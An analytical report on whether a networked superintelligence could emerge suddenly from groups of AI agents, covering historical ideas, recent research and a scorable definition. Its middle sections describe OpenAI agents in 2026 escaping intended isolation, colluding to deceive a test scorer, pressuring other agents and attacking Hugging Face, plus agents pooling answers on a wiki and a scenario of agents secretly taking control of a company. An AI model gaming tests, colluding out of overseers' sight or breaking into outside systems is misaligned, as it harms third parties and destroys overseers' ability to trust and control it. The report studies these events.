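# How likely is a sudden superintelligence arising from networks of AI agents in the next few years, and how to prepare for it

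## The idea of a superintelligence that arises from a network

A networked superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) made up of connected AI programs, none of which is superintelligent alone. Each program might be good at some tasks and poor at others, but by passing messages and work to one another, they would together outperform the largest human organisations at nearly every kind of mental work. Some researchers think such a group could form without anyone intending to build it, roughly as markets do. Others expect superintelligence, if it comes at all, to come from a single system that a company builds on purpose, and still others expect no abrupt change. The idea of a networked superintelligence is older than the technology and has changed considerably since its first versions.

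### The basic terms

Most current AI products start from a base model, a large program that has learned from text, images and other data and that answers requests. The model behind a chatbot, for example, can describe ways to get from Lyon to Prague, but it cannot buy the ticket by itself. A developer turns the model into an AI agent by setting it up to pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on other software. An agent asked to book this trip would search the timetables, check the traveller's calendar, fill in the booking form and try again if the payment failed.

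A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or work and so affect each other's results. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how one might produce a financial report. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the task and assigns the parts. A second agent searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts the revenue and income figures from the documents, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The orchestrator then combines the results. Together, the agents produce a report that none of them has the skills to produce alone. Somebody designed the arrangement in this example, and it divides work the way an ordinary office does.

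Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any cognitive task that people routinely do. For example, the same AGI could keep a firm's accounts, plan a week of school lessons and draft a contract without anyone rebuilding it for each task.

Superintelligence lies well above artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions of it differ. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) sets a high bar, defining artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. As an illustration, it describes tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them, in perhaps a tenth of the time. A program that beats every human at the board game Go does not qualify, because it does only one thing. A system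 would come closer if it could outdo a whole pharmaceutical company at finding drugs, a car maker at designing cars and a finance ministry at planning a budget. The paper places AGI far lower, at roughly the level of the median person.

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it counts as sudden if it takes months or less. For example, takeoff would be sudden if an AI matched a typical office worker in January and outperformed entire research institutes by June, but gradual if the same change took fifteen years. The usual reason for expecting a sudden takeoff is recursive improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, and the better AI speeds up that research further.

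### From the global brain to AI services

The writer Peter Russell coined the term "global brain" in 1982, and the World Wide Web gave it a technical meaning in the 1990s. In 1996 Francis Heylighen, a researcher in cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), and Johan Bollen proposed algorithms intended to make the Web collectively intelligent. They compared web pages to neurons and hyperlinks to the connections between them. *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (Heylighen, 2011) describes the global brain as a self-organising network of people, computers, knowledge bases and communication links that makes decisions and solves problems. Nobody controls the network, and its intelligence comes from the interactions among all its parts.

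Both features, the lack of a controller and the ability that comes from interaction, remain part of the current debate. However, the definition sets no threshold, so it is hard to say when the global brain would have arrived, and a sympathetic reader could argue that it already has. Humans also did most of the thinking in that network, which makes it a poor guide to what a network of machines could do.

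In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) listed four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". People might become so closely linked to computers that they would count as superhuman themselves, or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain. Vinge expected one of these to happen between 2005 and 2030, a period that is nearly over. He set a lower threshold than Genewein and colleagues because a system only had to be more intelligent than a human, and it could be that while remaining far less capable than a large company.

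Vinge's idea of what would follow came from the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Vinge therefore expected the change to be fast, and thought its trigger might surprise even the researchers involved. If networks were widespread enough by then, Vinge wrote, it might seem as if all our devices had woken at once. Of the practical projects listed in the essay, Vinge thought the use of the internet as a combined human and machine tool was advancing fastest and might lead to superhuman intelligence first. Vinge's evidence was USENET, an early system of online discussion groups, but the example given was of people helping system administrators to keep their computers running. Vinge's confidence about the date rested largely on the steady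 improvement of computer hardware, which does little to explain how a useful network would become superhuman.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human can do, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it is best at work that divides into parts. Its builders can improve it by adding members or organising them better. *Superintelligence 5* adds its own caution that the collective intelligences we know, such as companies and governments, tend to be slower than the people in them.

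Bostrom also considered whether the internet could "wake up". In a passage reproduced on the quotation site organism.earth, he called it at least conceivable that a web-based system with ample computing power, lacking only one crucial ingredient, would "blaze up with superintelligence" once that ingredient arrived. This scenario already contains much of today's worry, but Bostrom's claim is modest, and he does not identify the ingredient in that passage.

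In *Reframing Superintelligence*, K. Eric Drexler (2019) described how superintelligence could arise without an awakening, through the gradual automation of AI research. He argued that AI research consists of tasks that people do, so if AI can gradually automate human tasks in general, it can gradually automate these too, and every step makes the next one quicker. Recursive improvement could then happen across a whole industry of tools and services, without any single agent rewriting itself. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", a very large range of services that each have a limited job, including the service of developing new services. In his example, a translation system might draw on superhuman knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology but still only translate text.

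Drexler meant much of this as reassurance. He argued that a collection of services need not have its own goals or behave like one agent, and that people would guide the development of the services because they want them to be useful. His report therefore supports the claim that a group of services could have superintelligent ability, but argues against the idea that a single mind would emerge from the network. He left the question partly open, however, by listing the conditions for avoiding "emergent agent-like behaviors" among the subjects that need further study.

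By 2025, capable reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) were on the market, and people discussing the idea online could put rough figures to it. A company might run a thousand copies of such a model, each able to write a hundred research reports a day. If it reserved half of that capacity for the copies' own use, they could write 50,000 reports a day for one another. These figures are only illustrative, but a company could start a research swarm of this kind with equipment it already had. Unlike a network that nobody planned, the swarm would be started deliberately.

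### When the members of the network are agents

In a safety paper from December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", which holds that general intelligence may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it. The researchers, who credit Drexler as a forerunner, argue that AI skills are uneven, so agents have different strengths and can fill each other's gaps. They also argue that the most powerful models are too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper, more specialised ones and then need software to send each job to the right model. On this view, AGI would be more a "state of affairs" than a single entity, because it would consist of a mature economy of agents.

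Tomašev and colleagues worry most about this happening spontaneously. Developers who deliberately assemble an AGI from modules can build in safeguards, but people might not recognise one that formed by itself. They think the transition could be gradual or sudden. They say their proposals are for a future network, larger and more integrated than today's, so the paper is not evidence that such a system exists or is close. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a design for governing economies of autonomous agents, has since treated the hypothesis as a reason to check the safety of the whole network as well as each agent.

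In the second DeepMind paper, from June 2026, Genewein and colleagues discuss four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, groups of agents, and recursive improvement. These routes can operate at the same time and strengthen each other. On the group route, many AGI agents would form something like a fully automated corporation, either because somebody designed it or because a market in AI services drew them together. Genewein and colleagues call this plausible, and add that emergence in such systems is poorly understood. They also say AGI could turn out to be a "normal technology", with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone.

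The first paper is about how agents below the level of AGI might reach it together, and the second is about how agents that are already AGIs might together reach superintelligence. A network of something like today's agents would have to take both steps to become superintelligent, unless individual agents became AGIs in the meantime.

These papers differ from Vinge and the global brain mainly in the members of the network. A web page stores information for people to read, while an agent can read a request, make a plan, write a program and act on the result. Agents also have some advantages over people in a group. They can be copies of a single model, and a coordinating agent can in principle deal directly with every other agent, while the chief executive of a large firm can't deal directly with every employee.

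The other change is that agents now have standard ways to use tools and communicate with one another. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets models connect to outside tools and data in a common way. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, from 2025, does the same for communication between agents. With these standards, developers don't have to design a new connection for every tool or agent. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much for general ability as improvements in the agents themselves.

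In late 2026, agents do work ranging from a single office routine to projects that would occupy a team of specialists. As recently as December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed only software tasks of under three hours. Genewein and colleagues list a 2026 project that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language into another in under two weeks. AI systems have also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch, many of them in a form that a computer can check. They have found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system and drafted repairs for them. In medicine, groups of agents run tournaments between competing hypotheses about new uses for existing drugs. The most ambitious of these runs are still expensive, and the agents in a group often differ little from one another. Many groups consist of one general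 model given several sets of instructions, and they gain more from working in parallel than from specialisation.

### The question in four parts

As a prediction about the next few years, the idea makes four claims at once.

1. Superintelligence arrives by about the end of 2029. The bar is a system more capable than large human organisations across nearly all cognitive tasks, so neither an AGI at the level of one person nor a system that excels only at mathematics would meet it.
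2. It arrives through a group. The ability belongs to connected agents, and no single agent has it. A million copies of a human-level model could qualify, but a model that is superintelligent by itself could not, however many copies its owner runs.
3. It is unplanned. Nobody designed or ordered the group's ability, which appears from the members' interactions. People may have planned every agent and every connection for purposes of their own. A company that assembles a swarm in order to create superintelligence has planned the outcome.
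4. It is sudden. The passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes months or less.

Any of these claims can be true while others are false. If one laboratory automated its own research and had a superintelligent model within weeks, the first and fourth claims could be true and the second and third false. Drexler's services could make the second claim true while arriving step by step under human guidance. Even a very confident forecast of superintelligence by 2029 therefore directly supports only the first claim.

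## What would count, and whether the agent groups seen so far qualify

Estimating the probability of a sudden networked superintelligence by the end of 2029 requires defining in advance what would count, because two people can watch the same AI system and disagree about whether it is superintelligent. A network is even harder to judge because it may have no launch date and no single model to test. A clear definition also lets us check whether existing groups of agents qualify, including about 1,200 OpenAI agents that organised themselves during a security test in July 2026.

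### A definition that could be scored

One way to test the prediction is to turn its four claims into five conditions and ask a panel of judges whether any group of agents met all of them by 31 December 2029.

1. The group outperforms large human organisations at nearly all mental work. Before the forecast starts, the judges choose twenty fields, such as drug discovery, chip design, contract law and budget planning, and one leading organisation in each. The group has to beat that organisation in at least eighteen fields, on the same tasks and to the same deadlines.
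2. The group keeps this up for at least three months, so a single lucky result does not count.
3. No member can do it alone, even with all the computing power that the group used.
4. Nobody designed the group to have this ability or ordered it to acquire it.
5. Less than a year passed between the day AI first matched an ordinary worker across the same fields and the day the group met the first condition.

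The numbers are arbitrary, but a forecaster has to write some down beforehand. Otherwise, someone who predicted a superintelligence could easily count a strong team of coding agents as one, and someone who predicted none could keep raising the threshold.

Some of these conditions are harder to judge than they look. The judges can give a task to agents that belong to one company, but not to an economy of agents with thousands of owners. They would have to compare what that economy produced without being given the task with what the organisations produced. When they test a member alone, they also have to stop it from starting copies of itself, because it would then be a group again. As evidence of intention, the judges should accept a design or an instruction but not a hope, because companies hope for many things.

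Whether the fifth condition is met depends heavily on when human-level AI arrived. Someone who thinks it arrived in 2026 would have to call a superintelligence in late 2029 gradual, while someone who thinks it arrived in the spring of 2029 could call the same event sudden.

### What kind of group it might be

Very different groups could meet these conditions. Tomašev and colleagues compare some possible groups of agents to corporations, which can pursue an aim that none of their employees has, and others to financial markets, where people trade for their own reasons and prices combine what they know. A corporation can decide to enter a new country and then do so, whereas a market can produce a good estimate of next year's oil price but does not act on it. The scorable definition counts both kinds of group because it measures only ability. The difference still matters for safety, because a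 group with an aim might work around an attempt to stop it, while a market-like group is more likely to do harm as a side effect of its members' separate activities.

Groups also differ in how alike their members are. The patchwork hypothesis relies on a mix of agents, whereas copies of one model all have the same gaps in their skills. Copies can still split up a large job, and Tomašev and colleagues think the copies' aims may conflict less. But if one copy makes a mistake, the others may well make it too, and adding more copies won't help.

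Whether a group formed by itself is often a matter of degree. A company that assembles a thousand agents to design a drug has planned the team, but it may not have planned for the team to become good at law and finance as well. A developer can also train its agents to cooperate with any agent they meet, without planning the groups they form when they meet by accident.

A group of agents might also hire people, such as a chemist to run a reaction or an electrician to repair a server. Tomašev and colleagues would still call this a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, as long as the agents set the goals and coordinate the work while the people do narrow tasks. They point out that AGI or even superintelligence might be easy to reach with a human closely involved, which would make the achievement much less interesting. One test is whether the group's plans would change if it replaced the chemist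 with another one. If they would, the chemist is probably doing some of the thinking.

### Two ways to recognise one

Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival, so they look for signs of it in what groups of agents do. The main sign is that a network routinely solves tasks that none of its agents can solve alone, in enough different areas to amount to general intelligence. Suppose some agents can only search, others can only calculate and others can only write. They would meet this criterion if together they regularly produced sound engineering plans, legal advice and medical research.

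One proposal for detecting a transition to superintelligence is to track the hardest tasks that the best groups of agents can do, and how often new combinations of agents lead to new kinds of ability. It also involves monitoring the interaction graph, which has a dot for every agent and a line between any two that exchange messages or work. A cluster of agents that stays closely connected for a long time may be acting as a lasting "intelligence core". Since the transition could be continuous, the proposal includes following trends in collective ability as well as setting a threshold.

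These signs would miss some important cases and wrongly flag others. They are signs of general intelligence, so a network could show all of them and still do worse than a good university. Comparing the network with single members can also mislead. If each agent could do any of the work alone but would need a century, a million of them might outperform a large organisation without solving any task that was beyond a single agent. The deadlines in the scorable definition deal with this. Agents that coordinate through prices or a shared noticeboard may rarely contact each other directly, so the map would show few lines between them. It could also show a dense and stable cluster of agents that process card payments and can do nothing else.

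Whether a group acts as one agent is a separate question, and *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives a mathematical test for it. Roughly, a group is a collective agent if treating it as a single decision-maker with a goal correctly predicts what it does.

1. Describe the group in detail: what each member can choose, what it knows, what it wants, and how its strategy depends on everything else in the system.
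2. Propose a simpler model in which the whole group is one agent with one goal.
3. Write down two translations between the models. One, called τ, turns detailed events into simple ones. The other, called ω, turns a change to the detailed system into a change to the simple one.
4. Make a change, such as giving some members different preferences, and compare the models. The simple model is valid if it predicts the same outcomes, with the same probabilities, as the detailed model does after translation.

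If V stands for the detailed events, V* for the simple ones and y for the change, the requirement in the last step is

P(τ(V) after y) = P(V* after ω(y)),

and it has to hold for every change that the translation covers, including no change at all.

Jørgensen and colleagues' first example is a common type of learning program with two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict how much reward each action will bring. Neither part aims directly at getting the reward, but the researchers prove that modelling the pair as a single agent that maximises the reward is a valid simplification.

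Anything, even a rock, counts as an agent if it can be given a goal that scores all outcomes equally, because whatever it does then meets that goal perfectly. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes in at least some circumstances. They also prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold. Every member must follow a fixed rule, which it would keep even if the rest of the system worked differently, and the simple model must preserve all the information on which the group would act. A thousand thermostats with fixed settings would therefore not qualify, however well they heated a city.

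A simulation of voting shows that the answer can depend on how a group makes decisions. Five countries with 1,000 citizens in total vote on how much pollution to allow. Each citizen's satisfaction is

a·q − b·q² − d·Q²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d differ from person to person. In other words, citizens benefit from some local pollution but suffer from the total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. As a baseline, they predicted that nothing would change.

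When each country chose the median vote, the single-agent model's prediction error was 89% lower than the baseline's (0.142 versus 1.248). It was 95% lower under a system in which citizens state how much they value the outcomes and pay for the losses they impose on others. But when each country let one randomly chosen citizen decide, the model's error was 9% higher than the baseline's. So the same kind of population can behave much like a single agent under one voting rule and not under another.

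The test does not measure ability, so a very simple group could pass it and a market that designed better medicines than any company could fail. It is also hard to apply to real agents, because someone has to guess a suitable goal for the group, change the members' preferences and see what happens. The voting example has neither problem because the researchers built the whole world. So far the method is a proof of concept.

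### Some hard cases

A stock market combines the knowledge of millions of people, and no trader could set all the prices alone. But it does little besides set prices, and it cannot draft a law or design an engine, so it fails the first condition. It would still fail if AI agents did all the trading.

A large company does many kinds of work and can last for a century. But this definition compares a superintelligence with human organisations such as companies, so an ordinary company can't be one. A fully automated company might be a superintelligence if it outperformed the best human organisations in nearly every field. However, its owners would normally have built it to be as capable as possible, so it would fail the fourth condition.

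The same goes for a team of agents that an AI laboratory assigns to improve its models, though this may be the most likely of these examples to reach superintelligence. If the team's main product were a new model that was superintelligent by itself, the third condition would fail too. The agents would come closer to qualifying if the laboratory had started separate teams for chip design, office work and customer support, and those teams had begun helping each other without instructions.

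Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in early 2026, differs from the earlier examples because its agents belong to many people and nobody decides in advance what their conversations will lead to. But conversation is not evidence of ability, and agents may be posting what their owners told them to. Treating Moltbook as a serious candidate would require evidence that agents use it to finish work, across many fields, that none of them could do alone. The number of accounts or posts is weak evidence of this.

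### OpenAI's agents in July 2026

The best-documented case of agents organising themselves began with a test of hacking skills called ExploitGym. Each agent received a program with a specified security flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents in parallel and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The developers estimated that the specified flaw could not be used to retrieve the text in about 30 to 40% of the programs, which unintentionally left many agents with an impossible task.

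*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on 26 August, describes what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board. Around 95% of the agents in the attack that followed ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

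The agents had different tasks, but they soon found a way to work out the correct answer to any of them. However, they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got their answers. This was a problem for all of them, so they spent days on joint projects to understand and deceive the scorer. OpenAI was not actually running that check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

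About ten hours after the board began, another agent joined with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the newcomer became the most important coordinator of the early projects. It sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents, which often passed parts of the work to others. Most assignments still came from other agents. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, with its share falling from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, directly or through other agents.

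The group developed its own rules. Agents claimed ownership of jobs, asked others to hold off, and vetoed proposals. When one agent wanted to email a real person for access to a dataset, it asked the board first, and another agent vetoed the idea as manipulation of an outsider. Personal mailboxes took time to catch on. The first agent to open one never received a message in it, but another agent had the same idea about five hours later, and others copied the second agent. By 13 July, at least 19 agents had set up digital signatures to prove who had written a message, after one agent accidentally posted as another.

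The agents sometimes failed to coordinate. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about forty seconds to object, and went ahead when none answered in time. Other agents ignored requests to wait or overwrote each other's work.

Some experiments required agents that were willing to fail. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't find out how the scorer handled the submission, but it could leave information for the others. The main coordinator told some long-running agents to recruit agents for these experiments from those that had little budget left. A few recruits hesitated, and the recruiters pressured them by arguing that the results would help hundreds of others.

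The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of the same projects. The agents hoped to find records there that would reveal how the scorer worked. On 11 July, after one agent reported some success, hundreds of others left what they were doing and joined in. About 700 agents took part overall, including more than 90% of the 533 active on the board at that time. New coordinators divided the attack into separate areas of work.

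Wijk and colleagues had AI tools classify the stated motives of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or the records of earlier attempts. Direct assignments played a part for 25, and helping other agents for 21. (An agent could have several motives, and the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.)

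At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once. All eleven agents the analysis had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that day. The investigators think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know why. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. The main board was then about five days old.

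But the habit of making boards, and at least one convention, outlasted particular agents. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack* reports that OpenAI found agents had been leaving each other notes during training since May. OpenAI erased an earlier board a few days before the July group formed. After 13 July, agents that had not been in the first wave rediscovered the new board and adopted its signing convention.

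The investigators report several limits on their work. OpenAI chose the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed with them on seven questions, which did not include how training had led to this behaviour. They spent six days at the company, could not run the main model themselves, and had to let OpenAI remove confidential details. The records they received covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main week.

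The three investigators also had far too much material to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to search about 1,300 very long transcripts. Its findings contained mistakes and often reflected the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, so they may have made the group seem more impressive and better coordinated than it was. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that one investigator half-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". The numbers of agents and messages are probably sound, since the investigators could trace sampled messages to their writers, but the accounts of what agents were thinking deserve more caution.

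### The posts on a public wiki

OpenAI's agents also seem to have gathered on the open internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts, most of them on a German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used more than 3,700 different names, many of which mentioned OpenAI, and nearly all the edits came from a cloud service that OpenAI uses. This is good evidence that the agents were OpenAI's, though collusion.wiki calls its findings preliminary.

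These agents were looking up facts on the web, such as how common smoking was in the United States in 1990. They had plenty of time for the first question in a series, but sometimes only about a minute for each later one. Since many agents received the same questions, an agent could prepare if it knew what another had already been asked. They posted links from 24 May and began to coordinate in large numbers on 16 June, making around 13,000 edits in a week. The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a few edits in early July.

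The collusion.wiki researchers think this group was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face. They could see the posts but not the agents' private reasoning, so they know less about motives than Wijk and colleagues do, though the reason for pooling answers is fairly obvious. The wiki group did little more than share information and techniques, but its existence suggests that the July board was not just a product of one unusual test.

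### How alarming the July incident was

Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with cheating incidents from six months earlier, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The earlier incidents typically involved a single agent changing a test or opening an answer file, whereas in this one more than a thousand agents cooperated on projects that continued after individual agents were gone.

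In an explanation added on 30 August, Cotra described how another jump of this size could lead to a takeover. A group of agents might secretly establish itself inside an AI company, bring in the company's newer models, and gradually gain control as people handed over more of the work. Cotra thought the leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, by about the end of February 2027. The "50%" is an impression of how far things had moved, not a probability.

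Cotra's argument about losing control is serious, but its scenario differs somewhat from the event defined above. The group of agents becomes more powerful largely because the company keeps developing better models. If one of those models were superintelligent by itself, a group of agents could take over without superintelligence having arisen from the network.

The computer scientist Cal Newport saw less in the incident. *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?* first explained the "swarm" as an ordinary technique in which a program breaks its own task into smaller ones. Newport corrected this on 1 September, after readers pointed out that hundreds of separately started agents had found each other. The correction doesn't affect Newport's other objections. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its actions, and a model that has learned from science fiction may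 describe itself in similar language. Words like "collective" and "sacrifice" in the transcripts are therefore weak evidence of loyalty, though the agents' actual division of work is harder to dismiss.

An in-between position seems more convincing. In *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, an essay written with AI assistance, Rao argues that the agents clearly made plans and to some extent organised themselves, but that nobody has shown that they invented an ultimate goal of their own. Rao also notes that their theory about the scorer, though false, gave the group a shared purpose and kept hundreds of agents busy. The essay also cites the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who says that one can judge an attacker's skill only in relation to the defences it faced. OpenAI's defences were poor, so the attack's success may be weaker evidence of the group's ability than it first appears.

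Interconnects' *One resignation turned the embers* similarly suggests that the biggest short-term risk could be AI labs that don't take safety seriously enough. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, who is more troubled by malicious people deliberately deploying swarms with better tools for cooperation. Such a swarm could be very dangerous, but whoever launched it would have planned it.

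### Which conditions these groups met

The July group was unplanned in the sense that matters most here, because OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and no person gave them their joint projects or rules. But a researcher told Wijk and colleagues that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they worked together so readily. The wiki group also seems to have been unplanned.

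The July group was also clearly organised. For a few days it had the kind of busy cluster that Tomašev and colleagues would look for, with coordinators, specialists and a shared store of results. Nobody has applied the formal test of collective agency to it. The result about fixed rules probably would not exclude it, because the agents changed course when others made a discovery, most visibly on 11 July. But the agents quarrelled and had separate tasks, which counts against treating them as one agent, and their shared goal came from the test they were all taking.

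It is less certain that the group could do things no member could do alone. Wijk and colleagues think it reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar skill probably would not have reached alone. The experiments with submissions are the best example, because another agent had to receive the information afterwards. But the group never found a general way to fool the scorer in the period studied, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. Measuring how much agents gain from teamwork in general would require controlled comparisons.

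Neither group was persistent enough to qualify, because neither kept up a high level of ability for months. The July group was at its height for less than a week, and the wiki group coordinated on a large scale for about as long. However, new agents did pick up old conventions, which is a reason to expect more such groups.

The groups fall much further short on breadth. The July group had hundreds of capable agents and a great deal of computing power. It wrote software, broke into computer systems and managed a large project, all to pass a hacking test and get past a check that did not exist. The wiki agents mostly looked up facts. Neither group showed that it could run a hospital's finances, negotiate a treaty and design a car, let alone do these things better than specialist organisations. Even in hacking, the attack on Hugging Face does not show ability beyond that of a large organisation,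 because small human teams have broken into well-known companies many times.

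## Whether connecting agents makes the group more capable

Hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together in July 2026, but the investigators could not tell how much the agents gained by it. The same uncertainty applies to the idea of a networked superintelligence, which would have to be far more capable than any of its members. A larger group of agents can do more work, but whether it can do harder work depends on the task and on what the agents can offer one another.

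### How a group could outperform its members

Tomašev and colleagues base the patchwork hypothesis on gaps in individual agents' skills. But the gaps in their financial-report example are easy to close. One agent with tools for searching, reading documents and running code could write the whole report alone, and many agents on the market already have all three.

The argument is stronger when a gap in what one agent can do is hard to close. A developer who builds an agent for tax law adds instructions and checks suited to that work, which may make the agent worse at other jobs. Another agent may be the only one with access to a private database. A long project may also exceed one agent's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once.

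The simplest way for a group to gain is to work in parallel. One agent that has to read 500 company filings reads them one after another, while 500 agents can read them all at once. The limit is the part of the job that has to happen in order. If a share p of the work is divisible among n agents, the group finishes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

times faster than one agent would. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. Suppose that a project takes one agent 100 hours and that 90% of it is divisible. A thousand agents finish the divisible part in under six minutes, but the other ten hours remain, so the group is about 9.9 times faster and not 1,000 times. Even a million agents would not quite reach ten. If someone found a way to divide 99% of the project, however, the same thousand agents would be 91 times faster. The formula is optimistic, since it assumes that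 agents lose no time explaining things to each other.

Specialisation could fill the gaps that copies of one model share. One agent that has learned Hungarian tax law can help a thousand that have not. Genewein and colleagues think human organisations owe their collective intelligence mainly to parallel work and to differences between their members. They call it an open question whether copies of one language model given different instructions can complement each other in the same way. Nearly all the experiments below used copies of one model within each team, so they are poor evidence about networks that mix different models.

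An orchestrator can help by dividing the task and by reducing communication between agents. If n agents all talk to each other, they need n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 45 for ten agents and 499,500 for a thousand. If a thousand workers talk only to an orchestrator, they need a thousand channels. In *Networked AI*, Song, Jin and colleagues (2026) propose several levels of agents for this reason, and argue that such a network's resource needs would grow almost in proportion to the complexity of its work. But everything then has to pass through the agents at the top. If a thousand workers each send their orchestrator a one-page report, the orchestrator has to read a thousand pages before it can decide what to do next.

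Agents can also check each other's work, most easily by voting. Suppose each of 101 agents answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 60% of the time, the same as one agent. Copies of one model probably fall in between. If they all gave the same answer to half of the questions and voted independently on the rest, the majority would be right about 79% of the time. Voting lowers accuracy when agents are usually wrong. If each of 101 independent agents were right 40% of the time, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time.

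A reliable automatic check is much more useful than a vote, because the group then needs only one correct answer. If an agent has a 1% chance of proving a theorem, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A proof checker can identify the successful attempt, but no such program exists for a treaty or a business plan.

A shared memory, such as a noticeboard or a common folder, saves agents from repeating each other's failures. It can also outlast the agents that wrote in it, as the July board did. But agents that read the same notes tend to try the same things, so their mistakes become less independent.

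Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could also borrow skills from one another or buy them in a market, in which case a patchwork AGI might not need a central orchestrator. For example, the agent writing the financial report could hire a tax specialist for a single calculation.

Common protocols make such arrangements much easier to build. Connecting 20 kinds of agent to 50 tools could take 1,000 separate pieces of software, one for each pairing. With a standard like the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each agent and each tool needs only one, so 70 are enough. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets an agent publish an "Agent Card" describing what it can do, and lets other agents send it work. Together, the two standards let otherwise isolated agents use each other's skills.

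Agent Cards, the descriptions that agents publish of themselves, don't settle which agent should get a job. *SSR* (2026) presents a method for finding agents and tests it on 1,000 made-up cards and 250 made-up requests. For each request, a search program draws up a short list so that the orchestrator doesn't have to read every card. This makes a large market easier to search, but an agent that is bad at tax work can still publish a good card, and a buyer that knows no tax law may not notice that the work is bad.

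### Separating teamwork from extra computing power

A team usually uses more computing power than a single agent, so a higher score does not by itself show that teamwork helped. *PACE* (2026) gives a worked example in which three agents answer a question, read each other's answers, reply again and vote. They are right 70% of the time, compared with 60% for one agent that answers once. But the team uses about seven times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and has several chances to get the answer right. A single agent allowed to use as many tokens might have done equally well.

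*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compared a single agent with a team whose members had separate roles. The team had no advantage when both could call the model equally often. Even when the team had two to three times the computing power, both scored 0.739.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a much broader comparison. They gave single agents and teams the same tools and instructions and matched their overall computing budgets. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. The teams had up to four agents and took four forms:

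- independent agents, whose answers a program simply joined together;
- peers that debated with one another;
- workers under an orchestrator;
- workers under an orchestrator that could also talk among themselves (a "hybrid" team).

The results varied greatly. Each score below is the average share of tasks that single agents completed, and each change is relative to that score.

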